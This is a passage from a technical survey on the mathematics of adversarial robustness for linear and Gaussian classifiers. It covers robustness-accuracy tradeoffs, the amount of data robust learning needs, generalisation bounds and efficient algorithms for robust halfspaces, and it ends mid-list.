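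Robustness can cost accuracy on these tasks. With enough layers and unlimited data, the adversarially trained transformer reaches the lowest adversarial error that any classifier could achieve on each new task. Let r be the number of distinct variances (eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions in which μ has a non-zero component. Kumano proved that if the budget is smaller than ‖μ‖₂ and the transformer has at least r layers, the transformer loses standard accuracy exactly when ε > 0 and r ≥ 2.

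The condition follows from the formula for the weights. If every direction that separates the classes has the same variance, adding τ shrinks all the useful weights by the same factor, and the predictions stay the same. If the variances differ, adding τ changes the direction of the weight vector. In the two-feature example r is 2, and it would be 1 if the noise were equal everywhere. The best robust classifier for the task loses the same amount of accuracy, so the loss comes from the task itself. Under the same condition, a transformer with ordinary training does not reach the lowest adversarial error, even with unlimited data.

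Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention, which the theorem doesn't cover, and tested them on telling apart pairs of image classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. That drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

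### When one class is rarer

Real classes are often unequal in size. In Ling-Spam, for instance, about one message in six was spam. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the best robust classifier for this case. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and a share π of the inputs are positive, the best defence against an ℓ2 attacker is to predict "positive" when

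x·μ (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) > ½ ln( (1 − π)/π ).

If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero, so the budget does not affect the threshold. Otherwise, a larger budget moves the threshold further towards the rarer class. The attack in effect brings the classes closer together, so each input gives weaker evidence about its class and the classifier should rely more on which class is more common.

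Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, 20% positive inputs and a budget of 0.5. The threshold on x·μ doubles, from 0.69 to 1.39, which changes the errors as follows:

| | Standard error | Adversarial error | Positive inputs missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Robust optimum | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

The overall standard error rises by only 2.5 points, but the robust classifier misses almost two thirds of the rarer class, which would make it a poor filter if that class were spam. The gain is small too, since a classifier that always predicted "negative" would have an error of 20% with or without an attack.

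Here too, a more flexible classifier can't avoid the conflict. The attacker in effect expands a classifier's error region by ε in every direction. Among regions with the same Gaussian probability, those bounded by a hyperplane gain the least probability when expanded this way. Dobriban and colleagues used this to prove that for every classifier, there is a linear one whose standard and adversarial errors are both no higher.

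When three classes lie in a row, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle one. If the region assigned to the middle class is less than 2ε wide, an attacker can push every input out of it. No middle-class input is then classified correctly under attack, and unaltered inputs from the other classes that fall in the region are still misclassified. A small change in how common the middle class is can make its region disappear suddenly. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for classifiers with two parallel boundaries and conjecture that no other classifier does better than the best of these.

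### A robust feature that is sometimes wrong

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness reduces accuracy. It uses a data distribution in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each alone only weakly predicts the label.

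With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the average of the weak features has mean 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches y. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.08 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.04y to −0.04y, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The first feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.08 can't turn a 1 into a −1.

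Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy both with and without an attack.

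The factor of 19 comes from inputs where the first feature and the weak features disagree. Suppose the first feature is +1 and the weak features look negative. This could be an unaltered negative input whose first feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, or an attacked positive input whose first feature is correct, which happens 95% of the time. The two look the same, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. If it answers "positive", it is right on attacked inputs 19 times as often as it is wrong on unaltered ones. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of unaltered inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

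For a support vector machine with unlimited data, they proved that ordinary training leads to over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training leads to an accuracy of p on both. (This requires η to be at least 4/√d and p to be at most 0.975.)

Linear classifiers of MNIST digits behaved similarly. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. Tsipras and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the most informative pixels, and these were fairly robust even without adversarial training. Adding more pixels made them more accurate but less robust.

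In experiments with neural networks, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. If this reduction came only from a shortage of data, we would expect more images to make it smaller.

### The choice of norm and the fixed label

The conflict in this construction depends on the attack norm, because what Tsipras and colleagues call a "robust feature" is robust only against a particular attacker. An ℓ2 attacker would need a budget of 0.08 × 100 = 8 to shift all 10,000 weak features by 0.08, but only 2 to reverse the first feature. Against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1, a classifier that averages the weak features is still right about 99.9% of the time. That average is both the most accurate signal and the hardest for an ℓ2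 attacker to change, so the conflict disappears.

The conflict also requires the label to stay the same when the attack reverses most of the evidence for it. In log-odds, a correct first feature contributes ln 19 ≈ 2.9 in favour of the true label, and the weak features together contribute 32 on average. After the attack, the weak features contribute about 32 in favour of the wrong label. If the altered input had occurred naturally, it would almost certainly belong to the other class. Suggala and colleagues define adversarial risk to exclude changes that alter a reference judge's answer. If the judge were the best possible classifier, their definition would exclude most of these attacks.

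Whether a perturbed example should keep its original label depends on the application. A spammer who adds innocent words to an advertisement changes most of the evidence a word-counting filter uses, but the message is still an advertisement. The filter's designer has to treat the original label as correct, and making the filter robust does reduce its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argue that these small perturbations don't change people's judgements of images. That is a reason to keep the original label, but it also suggests that people use information that the researchers' model leaves out.

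### Are real classes far enough apart?

In all these examples the classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in common image data sets don't overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, and compared the smallest distance with the budgets researchers usually allow:

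| Data set | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

(They left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.)

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member makes no mistakes, even when an attacker moves every input by less than r. By the triangle inequality, each moved input is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that image classification has no built-in conflict between robustness and accuracy.

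The theorem is correct, but the distances are weak evidence that it applies. The theorem requires every possible image of one class to be far from every possible image of another, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the images in the data sets. Points in high dimensions are usually far apart even when their distributions overlap. If someone drew 5,000 points from each class in the example with 300 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over ten times the budget of 0.2. This data set would therefore pass the same test, even though no classifier can have an adversarial error below 21.2% on new points from those classes.

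People can recognise slightly altered images, which is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

Yang and colleagues' networks still lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 93.8% and an accuracy of 0% under attack. Adversarial training changed these to 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network was right on 99.8% of unaltered *training* images, so most of its mistakes came from a failure to generalise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this failure. On SVHN it raised the standard accuracy of one robust training method from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network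 with dropout had a standard accuracy of 96.7%, so a gap remained. These results support the view that current training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy, but not all of it.

The theorem allows a classifier with a boundary of any shape. A linear classifier has to separate the classes with one hyperplane, so wide gaps between classes are not enough to make it both accurate and robust. On the images of vertical and horizontal lines studied by Fawzi and colleagues, a quadratic classifier was much harder to fool than a linear one. Nakkiran has argued more generally that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy suffers because the available classifiers are too simple.

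Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the boundaries of the most accurate and the most robust classifiers, allowing boundaries of any shape. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. This holds for every attack norm, provided the difference between the two class densities grows steadily on either side of the accurate boundary. Both classes are almost equally likely close to that boundary, so moving it slightly adds few errors.

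With flexible classifiers, the loss of accuracy goes to zero as the budget does. At any fixed budget it can still be large, because the constant depends on the data and, for smooth boundaries, typically grows in proportion to the number of features. In the example with 300 weak features, where the best possible classifier is linear, a budget of 0.05 raises the standard error by half a percentage point and a budget of 0.1 raises it by more than 13 points.

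## How much data does a robust linear classifier need?

The best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes depends on the class mean μ, which a developer has to estimate from n examples. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk on those examples, so the weights partly fit noise in the sample, and the risk on new inputs is usually higher. Researchers call this difference the generalisation gap.

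The gap can be very large for deep networks. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classifies about 96% of its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, report the same 47% for such a network and about 87% on unaltered test images, so most of the failure appears only under attack. On MNIST the gap was small. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether robustness inherently requires more examples, and answered this for data simple enough to analyse mathematically.

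### One example can be enough without an attacker

Their main model is the pair of Gaussian classes from the previous section. They set the length of μ to √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size, and let the noise level σ be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). A single feature then gives almost no information about the class, but there are many features.

Suppose there are 160,000 features, every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and σ is 10. The developer has one labelled example and uses w = yx as the weights. Each weight is the correct value plus noise ten times as large. On new, unperturbed inputs, this classifier's margin averages about 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,000, so it misclassifies about 0.003% of them. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in a new input, so their products mostly cancel when summed over the features.

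An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation by moving each feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the noise in all the weights adds up. The weights average about 8 in absolute value, compared with 1 for the true μ. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the margin by about 320,000, twice the average margin. The same attack on a classifier with the true weights would lower the margin by only 40,000.

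Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √n. The Gaussian error formula gives these typical results:

| Training examples | Adversarial error |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

While noise dominates the weights, the attacker lowers the margin by about 0.8εdσ/√n. The average margin is d, so the classifier starts to resist the attack when n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². Because σ² grows like √d in this model, so does the number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples bring the adversarial error down to 1% for budgets up to 1/4. (One example is enough if the budget is below ¼d^(−1/4), or 0.0125 here.)

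### No other method does much better

A better learning method would still need most of this extra data. For their lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues drew the entries of μ at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the developer's best estimate of μ is a vector μ̂, and the uncertainty about the true μ is the same in every direction around it. Given the data, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred at μ̂, and negative ones follow a distribution of the same shape centred at −μ̂.

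If no entry of μ̂ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract μ̂ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The entries of μ̂ have a typical size of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 ln d) times as big. The attack therefore works if n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). In their theorem, every method has an expected adversarial error of at least ½(1 − 1/d) when n is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d. Apart from the logarithm, this bound on n matches the number of examples that suffice.

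Bhagoji and colleagues used a similar attacker, who moves the true class means toward each other. The attacker in this proof needs only the training data, not the classifier. The same two changes, one for each class, therefore fool every classifier trained on those examples, much as the same adversarial example can fool different deep networks.

The bound assumes that the developer knows nothing about μ and has only labelled data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that the extra examples don't need labels. They split the adversarial risk into ordinary accuracy, which takes labels to measure, and the stability of predictions inside the ball, which can be measured without them. With enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. In the example above, the classifier trained on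 one labelled input is right on nearly every unaltered input, so it could label seven more, and the average of all eight would resist the attack.

### When rounding removes the problem

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is 1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each feature of an input agrees with its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and τ is 0.1, so each feature agrees 60% of the time. One example again gives a standard error far below 1%. But an attacker can succeed with a budget much smaller than the features' values of 1 and −1. Even for a linear classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights, each feature adds only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the margin on average, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 cancels the average margin. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can have a small adversarial error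 at budgets above 3τ. At a smaller budget ε, a linear classifier needs at least about ε²d/log d examples. When ε and τ both shrink like d^(−1/4), this bound is again about √d, ignoring the logarithm.

The difficulty disappears if the classifier first rounds every feature to 1 or −1. This non-linear step removes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried a similar step there. They replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours take intermediate values.

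### How fast the remaining error falls

The averaging classifier works well in the first Gaussian model because its classes are far apart. In general, though, it converges to w = μ, the best classifier for unaltered inputs, whereas the best robust classifier uses the shrunken μ. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simulated a case with 50 features, noise of standard deviation 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. If the first feature has mean 0.6 and the others 0.1, the error formula gives w = μ an adversarial error of 37.2%, while the best possible is 30.9%. Averaging over more examples does not close this gap.

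Their own method estimates the mean and covariance from the data, solves for the attack that would bring the two estimated classes closest together, and builds the classifier for the classes that remain. Let r be the distance between the true classes after the best such attack, measured in standard deviations, so that the lowest possible adversarial error is Φ(−r/2). The method's adversarial error exceeds this minimum by at most a constant times

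e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

No method can do much better than this on every problem with the same r. The lower bound has the form e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n, where the o(1) term vanishes as r grows. The result covers every ℓp attack and any covariance, and the developer doesn't need to know the covariance.

The excess error falls in proportion to 1/n with or without an attacker, but the attack reduces r, which raises the constant of proportionality. In the example with one strong feature and 300 weak ones, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduces r from 4 to 1.6 and makes the exponential factor about 5 times as large. When the noise is equally strong in every direction and has standard deviation 1, an ℓ2 attacker multiplies the factor by e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2), which is about 730,000 for ‖μ‖₂ = 6 and a budget of ε = 3. Such a large ratio is less serious than it sounds, because these classes hardly overlap without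 an attack, so the excess error it multiplies is tiny.

These rates apply as n grows large compared with d, when the estimated mean and covariance are already close to their true values. In the example with eight images' worth of data and 160,000 features, n is instead much smaller than d.

### Guarantees for any distribution

Developers rarely know that their data are Gaussian, but learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any distribution. These guarantees depend on how flexible a class of classifiers is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* explains that the number of examples needed for learning in the worst case grows linearly with the VC dimension. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1.

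Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, asked how an attack changes this number. They represented the attack as a damaged classifier. A damaged linear classifier outputs "positive" if the whole ball around an input lies on the positive side of the hyperplane and "negative" if the whole ball lies on the other side. An input in the strip between counts as misclassified, whatever its true label. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which damaged classifiers can produce every pattern of correct and incorrect outputs.

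They proved that for linear classifiers and any bounded ℓp ball it is still d + 1. A short argument shows why it can't be larger:

1. Take any d + 2 labelled points. A classifier is right on point i under attack only if the signed distance vᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖_* is greater than ε.
2. These d + 2 distances depend linearly on only d + 1 numbers, the rescaled w and b. Some equation Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ = 0 therefore holds for every hyperplane, with the same coefficients cᵢ, not all zero. If the coefficients add up to less than zero, reverse all their signs.
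3. Suppose a classifier were right exactly on the points where cᵢ is positive. Then vᵢ > ε on those points and vᵢ ≤ ε on the rest, so Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ > ε Σᵢ cᵢ ≥ 0. This contradicts the equation, so no linear classifier produces this pattern.

Up to a constant factor, (D log(D/α) + log(1/p))/α² examples, where D = d + 1, are therefore enough to come within α of the lowest adversarial error of any linear classifier, with probability 1 − p. The guarantee assumes that the developer minimises the adversarial error on the training set, which is computationally hard in general. It also doesn't extend to every kind of classifier. Cullina and colleagues constructed classes for which an attack makes the VC dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller, depending on the class.

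### The extra term and the dual norm

The VC dimension ignores the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity takes it into account by measuring how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Give each training example a random sign sᵢ, either 1 or −1, and find the allowed weights whose margins agree best with the signs:

R = average over random signs of max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ).

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with high probability the gap between training and population risk is at most 2LR plus a term of order 1/√n. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the steepest slope of the loss, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the class of classifiers, which measures how well the class can match random noise. A class that matches noise well can also fit the quirks of a training set.

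Under attack, each margin falls by ε‖w‖_*, which is the same for every example. The quantity to maximise becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖_* · s̄,

where s̄ is the average of the random signs. This average is typically about 1/√n in size and is negative half the time. The attack can therefore raise the complexity by at most

ε/(2√n) · (the largest ‖w‖_* among the allowed weights).

Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to every ℓr attack. If the developer allows only weights with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, their extra term is

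εW/(2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

Both papers also prove matching lower bounds, up to a constant, so the dependence on d is a real property of the complexity. The table gives the last factor:

| Attack norm | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖_∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d |

The factor is the largest dual norm that a weight vector can have when the limited norm is 1. A vector of Euclidean length 1 can have an ℓ1 norm of √d if the weight is spread evenly, and an ℓ∞ attacker exploits all of it. If the developer limits the dual norm itself, its largest value is W, which doesn't depend on d. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a Euclidean limit, if the number of features quadruples, the developer needs four times as many examples to keep the extra term constant.

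Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty on ‖w‖_p with p no larger than the exponent of the dual norm, which is a reason to match the penalty to the attack. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at a time and found that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the adversarial generalisation gap, and that the gap grew with the number of features.

Robustness can still require more data when the dual norm is limited, because W may have to be larger. In the example with 160,000 features, the true μ has a Euclidean length of 400 and an ℓ1 norm of 160,000. A Euclidean limit large enough to include μ gives an extra term proportional to 400 × √160,000 = 160,000, and an ℓ1 limit large enough to include it gives the same term. The ℓ1 limit helps when a few features carry most of the information.

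### Why the results don't contradict each other

Cullina and colleagues found that an attack leaves the worst-case guarantee for linear classifiers unchanged, but in the Gaussian model the number of training examples needed rises from one to about √d, where d is the number of features. The results differ because the guarantee has to cover the hardest distribution, while the Gaussian classes are exceptionally easy to classify without an attacker. For 160,000 features, the VC guarantee requires at least on the order of 160,000 examples, with or without an attack. In the Gaussian model, the averaging classifier needed one example without an attack and eight with one.

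The Rademacher bounds are loose here too. In the same example, the complexity of the class, relative to the average margin, is about σ/√n even without an attack, and the attack adds only ε/√n. The bound becomes informative only after several hundred examples. For this model, it already requires a number of examples of order √d without an attacker. Robust learning does need that many, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, but ordinary learning needs fewer.

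### When examples and features grow together

A developer can't use an upper bound with unknown constants to work out whether 5,000 examples are enough for 1,000 features. Exact answers are possible in some models if the number of examples n and the number of features d both tend to infinity while the ratio n/d stays fixed, because random fluctuations then average out.

The averaging classifier shows how this works. Let ‖μ‖₂ = 2, spread evenly over the features, with noise of standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by half its mean. The errors then depend on the ratio alone:

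| n/d | Standard error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 16.2% |
| unlimited | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Adversarial training is harder to analyse because the weights solve an optimisation problem that involves all the data at once. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) solved the regression case in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They assume independent standard normal features, a target that is a linear function of the features plus noise, and an ℓ2 attack. The ratio n/d can be any fixed positive number.

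With unlimited data, the most robust weights are the true weights multiplied by a number below 1. In one of the paper's settings, the noise variance equals the variance the features explain, and the attack budget is 0.5. The paper's formulas give a factor of about 0.52 for this setting. Shrinking the weights by this factor lowers the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76 times the noise variance and raises the standard risk from 1 to 1.23 times the noise variance.

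When data are scarce, the same shrinkage can also help on unaltered inputs, because it counteracts noise in the estimated weights. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the standard risk when there are fewer examples than features (n/d below 1) and raises it when n/d is large. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a related proof that more training data can widen the gap in standard performance between robust and ordinary models. This can happen because each model approaches its own optimum, and the two optima can differ.

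They also found double descent, in which the risk rises as a model grows until it can just fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further. The attack budget changes the model size at which the risk peaks. In their regression model, the lowest risk comes before the peak, so the largest models are not the best.

According to Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, the mathematical method behind these results gives explicit formulas only when the attack is Euclidean and the features have equal variances. Their own results cover any attack norm and covariance, but assume unlimited data and are exact only up to constant factors.

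Taheri and colleagues (2020) and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) studied adversarial training for classification on Gaussian classes at a fixed ratio n/d of samples to features. Vilucchio and colleagues also keep this ratio finite in their work on score-preserving attacks.

### Following the training step by step

Those results describe the weights at the end of training. Sabelli (July 2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks the weights during training with streaming stochastic gradient descent. This method uses each example once, finding the worst ℓ2 change to it and then taking one gradient step. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples, n, and the ratio n/d measures training time.

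The data come from two Gaussian classes, which may have different means and different variances in each direction. As d grows, the adversarial risk as a function of n/d approaches a fixed curve described by a system of differential equations. Solving these equations predicts the learning curve without running the training.

Sabelli obtains the most detailed results for regression on a single Gaussian cloud. In ordinary regression without noise, a small enough constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the solution, where every example has zero error and so no longer moves them. Under attack, no constant step size guarantees this, because the worst-case error of an example is not zero at the robust solution, and each new example pushes the weights off it again.

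Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as in ordinary regression with a step size and a ridge penalty that both adapt during training. If training converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge regression. This agrees with the earlier finding that ε‖w‖_* acts like a penalty whose strength depends on how well the model fits.

### Memorising wrong labels

At the far end of the scale are models with vastly more features than examples. They can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, and sometimes still predict well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that it can survive adversarial training. Their data have two classes centred at μ and −μ with independent noise in each feature, and a small share η of the labels may be wrong. Gradient descent on the adversarial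 exponential loss fits all the training data. The standard error nonetheless falls, as training continues, to at most

η + exp( −C (‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖_*)² / ((C′ + ε)² d) ),

where C and C′ are constants. The second term vanishes as d grows if ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4) and the budget is moderate. Chen and colleagues prove that the adversarial error can come close to its optimum too, although the gap between the two errors is larger for attack norms above ℓ2.

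The classifier can memorise a wrong label harmlessly because, with so many features, the noise in one example is almost at right angles to the noise in every other. Adjusting the weights slightly along that example's noise makes the classifier fit the wrong label and hardly changes its predictions on new inputs.

This takes far more features than examples. The theorem requires the number of features d to be at least a constant times n² log n, where n is the number of examples, so n/d goes to zero as n grows. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget small enough for the training data to stay separable under attack, and it does not cover the ℓ∞ norm. Under other conditions, Sanyal and colleagues found in 2021 that robust classifiers cannot fit noisy labels, and that ordinary classifiers which do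 fit them are unlikely to be robust.

### From Gaussian clouds to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues tested their idea on real images by training networks on subsets of different sizes. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough for both kinds of accuracy to level off, and standard accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

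This supports the view that robust networks are trained on too little data, which Schmidt and colleagues offered as a partial explanation. It doesn't confirm the √d law. In the Gaussian model, every feature has independent noise and its own unknown mean. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the d in the formula can't simply be the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits had 50 times as many pixels as the originals, but there is no reason to think a robust classifier for them would need seven times as many examples.

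The lower bound also applies to a developer who knows nothing about μ, whereas a network's design assumes some things about images, for example that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. This could reduce the data the network needs. The rounding example shows how much this can matter, since two distributions that are equally easy to learn without an attacker can require very different amounts of data with one.

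A large gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that only more images would help. Yang and colleagues used dropout to narrow the gap on SVHN with the same training set.

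## Can adversarial error itself be minimised, or only a substitute for it?

The guarantee based on the VC dimension assumes that the developer can find the linear classifier with the lowest adversarial error on the training set. Adversarial training instead minimises a convex surrogate, because computers can do this quickly. A developer may want to know whether any algorithm can minimise the adversarial error directly in a reasonable time and, if not, whether minimising the surrogate gives an equally good classifier, at least when data are plentiful.

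### When some hyperplane withstands every attack

The adversarial error is easy to minimise if the training data are robustly separable. A classifier then has to satisfy y(w·z + b) > 0 for every point z in the ball around every training example. For each z, this is a linear condition on w and b. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the solutions form a convex set.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, search this set with the ellipsoid method. (A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, and theorists also use the word for linear classifiers.) The method has four steps:

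1. Start with an ellipsoid in the space of weights that is large enough to contain a solution.
2. Attack every training example, using the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid. If every attack fails, stop.
3. If an attack succeeds, it produces a point z that these weights misclassify. Every solution must classify z correctly, which rules out at least half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the remaining part in a new, smaller ellipsoid and return to step 2.

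For example, suppose the centre is w = (1, 1), with no offset, and one positive example is (2, −1). These weights classify it correctly, with a score of 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1 can move it to (1, −2), where the score is −1. Every solution must give (1, −2) a positive score, so the method can discard all weights with w₁ − 2w₂ ≤ 0, including (1, 1).

The number of rounds grows with d² times the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution, so the method takes polynomial time.

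Robust training can be intractable for classifiers more flexible than linear ones. Quadratic classifiers are easy to train when there is no attacker. But Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that training them to withstand ℓ∞ attacks is intractable, even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists.

### Random label noise

Real training data contain wrong labels, so there may be no classifier that satisfies every condition. In the simplest model of noise, each label is wrong with the same probability η < ½. If a linear classifier has zero adversarial error on the correct labels, its adversarial error on the noisy labels is η, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve.

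The hinge loss can lead training astray here. If a classifier gives an input a large correct margin, a flipped label turns this into an equally large negative margin, which has a high loss. Minimising the average loss can therefore pull the hyperplane towards the data. Montasser and colleagues correct for this by tilting the hinge loss. They limit the weights to ‖w‖_* ≤ 1 and set the loss at margin m to

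(1 − λ)(1 − m/ε) if m ≤ ε, and λ(1 − m/ε) if m > ε,

where λ is slightly larger than η. With λ = 0 this is an ordinary hinge loss, apart from scaling. With a positive λ, the loss keeps falling beyond ε, only more slowly.

Suppose the noise rate is 10%, and a classifier labels an input correctly with a margin above ε. Raising that margin by another ε adds 0.1 to the average hinge loss, all of it from flipped labels. With λ = 0.11, the flipped labels add 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089, but the correct labels subtract 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099. The average loss therefore falls by 0.01, so minimising it no longer favours a smaller margin.

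The tilted loss is still convex, and a standard gradient method minimises it in polynomial time. The resulting classifier's adversarial error is at most η plus any small tolerance the developer chooses, but at a slightly smaller budget, (1 − c)ε for any constant c above zero. The number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1 without noise and 25 at a noise rate of 40%. The developer must know the noise rate to set λ. The proof also assumes that labelling errors are equally likely for every input, whereas people who label data probably make more mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

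### Noise in any pattern

If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, the problem is very hard even without an attacker. There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier that does even slightly better than guessing. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore set a more modest goal. Their algorithm may aim at a slightly smaller budget, and its error may be slightly higher than the best possible. For example, if some linear classifier has an adversarial error of 10% at a budget of 0.1, the algorithm should find one with an adversarial error of about 11% or less at a budget of 0.09. (They scale the inputs so that none has a norm above 1.)

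The algorithm uses an online learner, a method such as the perceptron that sees examples one at a time and adjusts its weights after each mistake. If some linear classifier gets every example right under attack, the online learner makes at most M mistakes. M is of order 1/ε² for an ℓ2 attack and (log d)/ε² for an ℓ∞ attack. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first.
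2. Find all the training examples that the resulting classifier gets wrong under attack.
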